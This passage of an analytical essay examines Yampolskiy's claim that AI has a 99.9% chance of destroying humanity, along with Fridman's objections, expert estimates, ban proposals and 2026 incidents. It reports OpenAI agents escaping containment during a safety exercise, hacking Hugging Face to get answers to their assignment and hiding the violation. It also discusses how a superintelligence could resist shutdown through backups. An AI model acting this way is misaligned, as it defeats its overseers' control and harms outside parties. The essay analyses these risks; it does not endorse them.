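The model treats every decision as a separate chance of failure, but confidence in a proof doesn't apply to each decision separately. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that a proof covering everything the system will do is correct. If it is correct, all $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ decisions are safe, so the chance of a safe century is at least 99.9% however many decisions the system makes. Yampolskiy could answer that a system that keeps learning soon differs from the one the engineers verified. That is a fair point, but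 the risk then depends on how often the system changes without a new check, and hardly at all on the billion decisions it makes each second.

Yampolskiy's argument also requires failures to be fatal. Fridman objects that there is "a big leap" between getting a model to do something unintended and destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replies that damage is proportionate to capability, so today's failures are small only because today's systems are weak. But even if a more capable system could do more damage, most of its failures might still be minor. Suppose the system makes one error a second, or about 3 billion in a century. For even odds of survival, no more than about one error in 4.6 billion can be fatal. Fatal errors probably don't occur at random among the others, which makes that limit less hopeless than it sounds. People, for example, make thousands of mistakes a year but hardly ever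 kill anyone by mistake.

The remaining assumption is that the risk doesn't fall. If $h_t$ is the probability of extinction in year $t$, given survival until then, the total risk over $T$ years is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-h_t).$$

Three invented cases show how much depends on the yearly risk:

| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% every year | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
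| 0.1% every year | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5% in the first year, then halving each year | 9.7% | 9.7% |

Any constant risk eventually leads to disaster, which is the claim Yampolskiy makes most often. But a 99.99% chance of disaster within a century requires a constant risk of nearly 9% a year. If people correct errors fast enough for the risk to keep halving, the total risk never reaches 10%.

Yampolskiy replies that correction works only for a while. Once the gap in intelligence is large enough, defenders must protect an infinite surface against an attacker who needs just one exploit, so he expects the risk to rise. He also thinks safety research is falling behind. He says ten times the computing power produces a better model, but ten times the money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, or any other organisation would not produce ten times the safety.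 This is a serious reason to doubt that the risk would halve every year.

It also means that his estimate is only as sound as his argument about control, and that the arithmetic adds little support. A superintelligence that makes a thousand decisions a day is dangerous enough if the gap makes control impossible, while one that makes a billion a second need not kill anyone if people can keep correcting it.

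### Other people's estimates

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates ranging from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50% (the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy). It calls these figures "guesstimates" and takes them from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

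Many more people heard such figures in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and gave his own odds of extinction. The estimates in circulation answer rather different questions:

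| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers Fridman talks to | 1–20% | AGI killing all humans, no period given |
| About 2,700 AI researchers in a 2023 survey | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Human extinction within 100 years |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | 10–20% | AI ending humanity, no period given |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |

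Fridman's range is his impression from conversations with people who had chosen to build the technology. The survey is much better evidence of what researchers in general believe. Altchek reports its 5% figure, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean of 14.4%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns that many experts don't give a time period for their estimates and that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power. Reported estimates vary even for one person. Axios puts Hinton's estimate at 10–20%, not 50%.

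The period an estimate covers can matter more than the percentage. If Hubinger's 10% applied to every decade of a century, the total risk would be about 65%, much closer to Yampolskiy's estimate than to the median researcher's. The total would be lower if the risk fell after the first decade, as Hubinger may well expect.

Christiano wrote in September that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die. Yampolskiy would agree with nearly all of that. They differ over whether anyone can make alignment robust enough, and Yampolskiy bases his number on the assumption that nobody can.

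For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements, which Field sorted using Yampolskiy's own classification of objections to AI safety. The answers formed two clusters, close to Yampolskiy's distinction between tools and agents. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and thought catastrophic risks were overstated, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

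35% of respondents agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Yampolskiy tells Digital Disruption that he hears the same suggestion after every interview. He answers that a superintelligence would be distributed, have backups and be smarter than anyone trying to turn it off.

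Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests teaching the concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about them, so the survey can't show that learning the arguments makes anyone worry. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship Field belonged to. More than three-quarters of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is a much weaker claim than that catastrophe is nearly certain.

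### Reception and later interviews

Altchek put the 99.9% in her headline and contrasted Yampolskiy with others who were more hopeful, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who thought people could simply unplug an AI that developed free will. The number has since come up in many of Yampolskiy's podcast appearances, including on Joe Rogan's show and The Diary Of A CEO. Nielson opened with 99.99%, and Hagens brought up odds "north of ninety-nine percent" about 23 minutes into their conversation. VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) uses the figure in its headline but not in its summary of what he said.

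Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that other professionals either say everyone already knows no software is safe or say they will use AI to help make AI safe when the time comes. He added that there was "no really counterargument so far". That is too strong, because the Cambridge centre's reply and Melo and colleagues both answer the claim that computability theory rules out control, though neither shows how to control a superintelligence.

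He has little reason to disown the number. When Hagens asked how to talk about the worst case without causing fear and paralysis, he replied that "fear and paralysis from people developing superintelligence is what we hope for". However, Hubinger's 10% was enough to cause alarm in September 2026, and Yampolskiy's case for stopping doesn't depend on a near-certain probability either. When Fridman doubts that companies could easily turn today's AI into an independent agent, Yampolskiy grants that Fridman may be right and asks him how likely he is to be wrong. Even at 10%, Yampolskiy says, "we're betting all of humanity". Fridman agrees that the probability is not 1% or 0%.

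## Should development stop before AI has done great harm?

Yampolskiy and Fridman both accept that AI could become dangerous. In practice, they disagree mainly about what to do before then. Fridman would keep building in the open until dangers appear, then let engineers and regulators respond. Yampolskiy thinks that would be too late and wants nobody to build a general superintelligence.

### The case for carrying on

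Fridman argues on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI progresses gradually, so people who use GPT-4 build up intuitions about GPT-5. They won't guess its abilities exactly, he says, but they can anticipate the kinds of damage it might do and prepare for them. He can't see how a single step could lead from a system that helps people write emails to one that destroys civilisation.

He also regards the systems of 2024 as tools that lack agency and can't deceive people on the scale that mass murder would require. He thinks much of what companies say about superintelligence is marketing. It seems to him technically hard to build a system that makes its own decisions and hides them from everybody. It also isn't obvious that a company would want to build one, because it couldn't make money from a system it no longer controlled.

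Fridman also has seen no AI system do significant damage, so he finds it unclear what anyone should defend against. He argues that engineers could learn a lot from a small disaster but can do little with the mere possibility of a takeover. He trusts people to react once something goes wrong, and is wary of alarm before then. He recommends Pessimist Archive, a project that documents old scares about new technology, including a century of worry about robots. Cars frightened people too, and by his figures they kill 30,000 to 40,000 Americans a year, but he thinks most people who weighed those deaths against the benefits would still keep cars.

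Fridman also cites a post in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun says that open research and open-source software are the best ways to understand and reduce the risks. LeCun adds that people build AI, unlike a natural phenomenon, so they decide what it becomes and control the risks. Fridman asks Yampolskiy to argue LeCun's side, and Yampolskiy says he can't.

### What developers know about a new model

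Yampolskiy answers LeCun's second point by saying that developers grow today's models instead of designing them. After six months of training, he says, it may take two or three years to work out a model's basic capabilities. He is right that nobody designs these abilities one by one. But companies still choose whether to train a model and whether to release it, so LeCun is right that people have some agency over AI. Yampolskiy's own proposal that developers stop depends on that agency.

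Yampolskiy also doubts that the warning will come in time. He imagines a model that starts a nine-month training run at about human level and becomes superintelligent after two months. If developers test the model only at the end, a dangerous system will have existed for seven months before anyone tests it. Testing copies during training would shorten that gap, but only for abilities the developers thought to test for.

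Fridman grants that models have hidden abilities but expects them to be about as dangerous as the known ones. GPT-4 might turn out to write Chinese poetry, for example, which wouldn't make it anywhere near uncontrollable. Yampolskiy mostly repeats that testers can't rule out abilities they haven't found, but this doesn't show that those abilities would be much more dangerous. His better reply is that a general system can keep learning. Like a child, it may be harmless when people test it and become far more capable later.

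They also disagree about a system that waits for years while it gathers resources. Fridman thinks the wait would help the defenders, because the system would need access to power grids, airlines and government, and bureaucracies would take a decade or two to trust it. Yampolskiy answers that software already runs much of this, and that if an AI does the job more safely, people will demand that it take over. A long wait helps only if people use it to look for problems, and the system's good record would give them a reason to look less.

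Yampolskiy concedes that LeCun is "historically" right about open source, because a community of users tests and debugs the code. But he thinks making AI agents open source amounts to giving weapons to psychopaths. He also fears that three harmless releases will make a fourth seem safe. Fridman replies that AI improves by degrees, unlike a nuclear weapon, so researchers can study bad tendencies while models are weak and change the policy later. That is reasonable for weak models, but it requires people to recognise the last safe release, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

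### The forecast of AGI in 2026

When Yampolskiy cited prediction markets that pointed to AGI in 2026, Fridman wanted to know how they defined it, and recalled confident forecasts about self-driving cars. The Decoder had reported in 2023 that users of Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, expected human-like AI by 2026. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus gave these figures:

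| Question | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI system | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | 28 months | 8 to 117 months |

The date for the weaker system is about a year later than the one Yampolskiy gave, a fairly small error. The date for general AI is four years later. Fridman was right to ask about definitions, because Yampolskiy's strict definition includes physical work, and nobody has built a system that meets it. Yampolskiy thought the models of 2024 already beat the average person by a looser standard, average performance across common human tasks.

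The forecasts don't fit together very well either. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives a superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general AI. Medians don't add exactly, and different people answered each question, but the forecasts still aren't precise enough to plan around a particular month. Yampolskiy called such forecasts the best humanity has. Forecasters on the same site put the chance that humans are extinct five years after AGI at 1%, although those who wrongly predicted survival couldn't be penalized because nobody would be left to score them.

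Yampolskiy says that if the only disagreement is over decades or years, he "can go with that". Fridman thinks the difference matters more, because engineers would have a better chance of developing safety tools if they had decades.

### A pause that ends on a condition

In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. According to The Decoder, the call had no effect on the industry's pace. Yampolskiy tells Fridman that a pause should depend on capabilities, not time: "Pause until you can do X, Y, Z." Developers could go ahead once they were able to explain, predict, verify and control their systems, and communicate with them without ambiguity. If Yampolskiy is right that they can't do this, the pause would become a permanent ban.

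This proposal is clever because people could accept it whether or not they think control is possible. But it works only if a controllable system could meet the conditions. Yampolskiy's conditions include explaining "everything" about a system and predicting all its intermediate steps, which he has already argued nobody can do. When Fridman asks for explicit capabilities that could be written down, Yampolskiy lists tools but doesn't set a pass mark for any of them. Someone who thinks control is possible might fairly suspect that the pause would never end.

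Yampolskiy has since hardened his wording. In July 2024 he told UofL News that development should wait until someone proves that a safety mechanism scales to any level of intelligence. UofL News' *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) still described his aim as a pause until developers establish controls. By September 2026 he was telling The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and the ban must be permanent. Because he thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, the practical difference is small, but under a permanent ban developers could no longer resume work by proving him wrong.

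The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is closer to Yampolskiy's earlier position. It calls for a prohibition on development until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, counted over 15,000 signatures on 22 October, and the Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. It is unclear whether Yampolskiy signed. The Statement's condition is easier to meet than his because scientists could reach a consensus without a proof that covers every level of intelligence.

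He also wants to shift the burden of proof. Carmakers and drug companies have to show that their products are safe, he says, whereas AI companies deploy what they like and expect him to explain how it will kill everyone. Fridman says this is because the technology is new and regulators are slow. Yampolskiy has the stronger argument, but his examples support a lower standard than the one he asks for. Regulators approve a drug when trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms, without requiring the maker to prove that it "cannot mess up". Anthropic accepts part of the principle. In a statement quoted in Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, the company said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. But a check before deployment would still miss the danger that Yampolskiy thinks arises during training.

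His moral argument is that developers are running an experiment on 8 billion people who haven't agreed to it. He says they couldn't give informed consent even if they wanted to, because nobody understands the system well enough. Taken alone, this argument would also have ruled out the printing press and the internet, since nobody could have given informed consent to their long-run effects. And people waiting for a cure haven't consented to a halt. Superintelligence is different because the harm might be total and irreversible, so the argument is only as strong as the case for expecting that harm.

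### Whether narrow AI can be kept separate

Yampolskiy says people could get most of the benefits from narrow systems. A narrow system could work on ageing just as another worked on protein folding, "using a system which doesn't also play chess". He proposed to Hagens that developers stop training models on all available data and instead pick one problem and train a model to solve it for a human user. Narrow systems would also be easier to test. Someone who builds a flight scheduler can check that no trip starts after the traveller has to arrive, but nobody can list the equivalent checks for a system that does new physics.

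Protein folding is easy to classify as a narrow task. Software is harder to classify, because writing it is one kind of task but a program can do almost anything. A system that did only AI research would be narrow in subject but might still start the self-improvement that Yampolskiy fears most. Narrowness doesn't prevent misuse either, since a model that designs viruses can be as specialised as one that predicts how proteins fold.

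In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would put the line into law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is much nearer to AGI than to what Yampolskiy calls superintelligence. The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

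Reason treats this as a fault in the bill, but any rule that allows only narrow AI would have the same result. Yampolskiy told Fridman that GPT-4 was already "well beyond narrow AI". Stopping at narrow AI would therefore mean withdrawing or at least freezing general assistants. He seems unsure how much he wants that. He advised readers of UofL News not to pay for AI subscriptions, because the money buys computing power, but then said that students who don't use AI will become obsolete.

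The benefits lost to a ban depend on how well narrow systems could replace more general ones. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Yampolskiy expects narrow systems to provide most of these benefits but offers no estimate. The success of a specialised system at predicting protein structures is good evidence that such systems can do important science. It is weaker evidence that they can solve problems that cut across many fields, which may include ageing.

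### Getting everyone to stop

Yampolskiy has little hope that anyone will listen. He compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. A company that is 1% better than its rivals takes more of the profit, so companies accept the risk. But he also appeals to the self-interest of the people who run them. They are young and rich, he says, and don't have to press a button that would kill them too.

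Both can be true, depending on how dangerous the leaders think the technology is. In a simple model that is not his, let $p$ be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, $L$ the loss if it does, and $W$ the prize for building it safely. If no rival is going to build one, a company gains by going ahead only when

$$(1-p)W > pL, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

A chief executive who counts extinction as nine times as bad as the prize is good would stop if she thought $p$ was above 10%. But if a rival will build superintelligence anyway, stopping would barely reduce the danger and would lose her the prize, so she keeps going even when $p$ is much higher. This is why Yampolskiy told Hagens that everyone has to stop at the same time, with the United States and China putting pressure on the laboratories.

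That may be feasible while only two countries can afford to compete. But Yampolskiy expects computing to get so cheap that "any kid in the garage" can train a dangerous model, perhaps within five years. A billion-dollar training run would become a million-dollar run in about ten years if its cost halved every year, or in three years if it fell tenfold every year.

Yampolskiy therefore calls limits on the size of models "security theater". He says the terms are vague and nobody can meaningfully monitor a training run in progress. He still strongly supports the rules, because red tape slows the work and moves money from computers to lawyers. His candor gives opponents an easy reason to distrust any safety rule he backs, and bad rules could also slow narrow AI and safety research. His position also fits poorly with a permanent ban. He told Hagens that "not doing things is very easy", which is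 true for one company, but enforcing a permanent ban on everyone, including people working in garages, would need the kind of surveillance he fears in the hands of a dictator.

The American ban that encouraged Yampolskiy suggests that governments can act quickly against a finished model, though it was narrower than a full ban. Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026) reports that in June officials ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers. The dispute was over models with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, and it offers little evidence about whether a government could stop a training run.

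### The accidents of 2026

In 2024, Fridman could fairly say that he had seen no independent agents, but that is no longer true. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Yampolskiy told Hagens that thousands of agents had worked together for four months, a larger event than either account describes.

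Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. The office was promoting a ban at the time and gave details only of the OpenAI case.

These incidents weaken Fridman's position on agency but partly support him on scale, because the damage was far smaller than the destruction he and Yampolskiy were discussing. They support Yampolskiy's warning that a system can be dangerous before anyone decides whether to release it, since the OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise. But the agents broke the rules over an assignment and left messages about it, rather than waiting and gathering strength. The absence of a catastrophe from GPT-5 or GPT-6 neither supports nor refutes Yampolskiy, who allowed at the start of the podcast that developers might do a good job up to GPT-7.

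Yampolskiy claims that AI accidents work like vaccines, in that a small harm prepares the public to tolerate a larger one. After an accident that kills 12 people, he says, everyone will point out that smoking kills more, and the work will go on. Fridman thinks it matters how people die, and that a killing by an AI system would cause far more alarm than a failure of ordinary automation.

Development has continued so far, but people have become more alarmed. Yampolskiy told Hagens he thought at least two laboratories had paused their most advanced research for a couple of weeks. He also mentioned a letter in which perhaps 1,200 people at leading laboratories asked the government to make it possible for them to slow down. Sanders and Casar cited the incidents when they announced their bill. According to Reason, Casar called in November for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement,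 which he thought some Republicans might support. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in both Britain and America want to ban superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

This is more or less the response Fridman predicted, although much of it consists of proposals, including bills that are not law. But Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous, just after the company said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of them. Yampolskiy told Hagens he would have expected the Hugging Face attack to scare people out of building anything more capable, though someone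 who believed the vaccine theory should have expected them to carry on.

How long people can safely wait for clearer evidence depends partly on how fast the models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Gradual progress gives people a warning, as Fridman says, but they have less time to act on it when models improve faster.

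Governments and companies could agree now on which capabilities should trigger a stop, even if they don't believe that control is impossible. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, which complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Such a promise is hard to enforce while the company alone decides when it applies.
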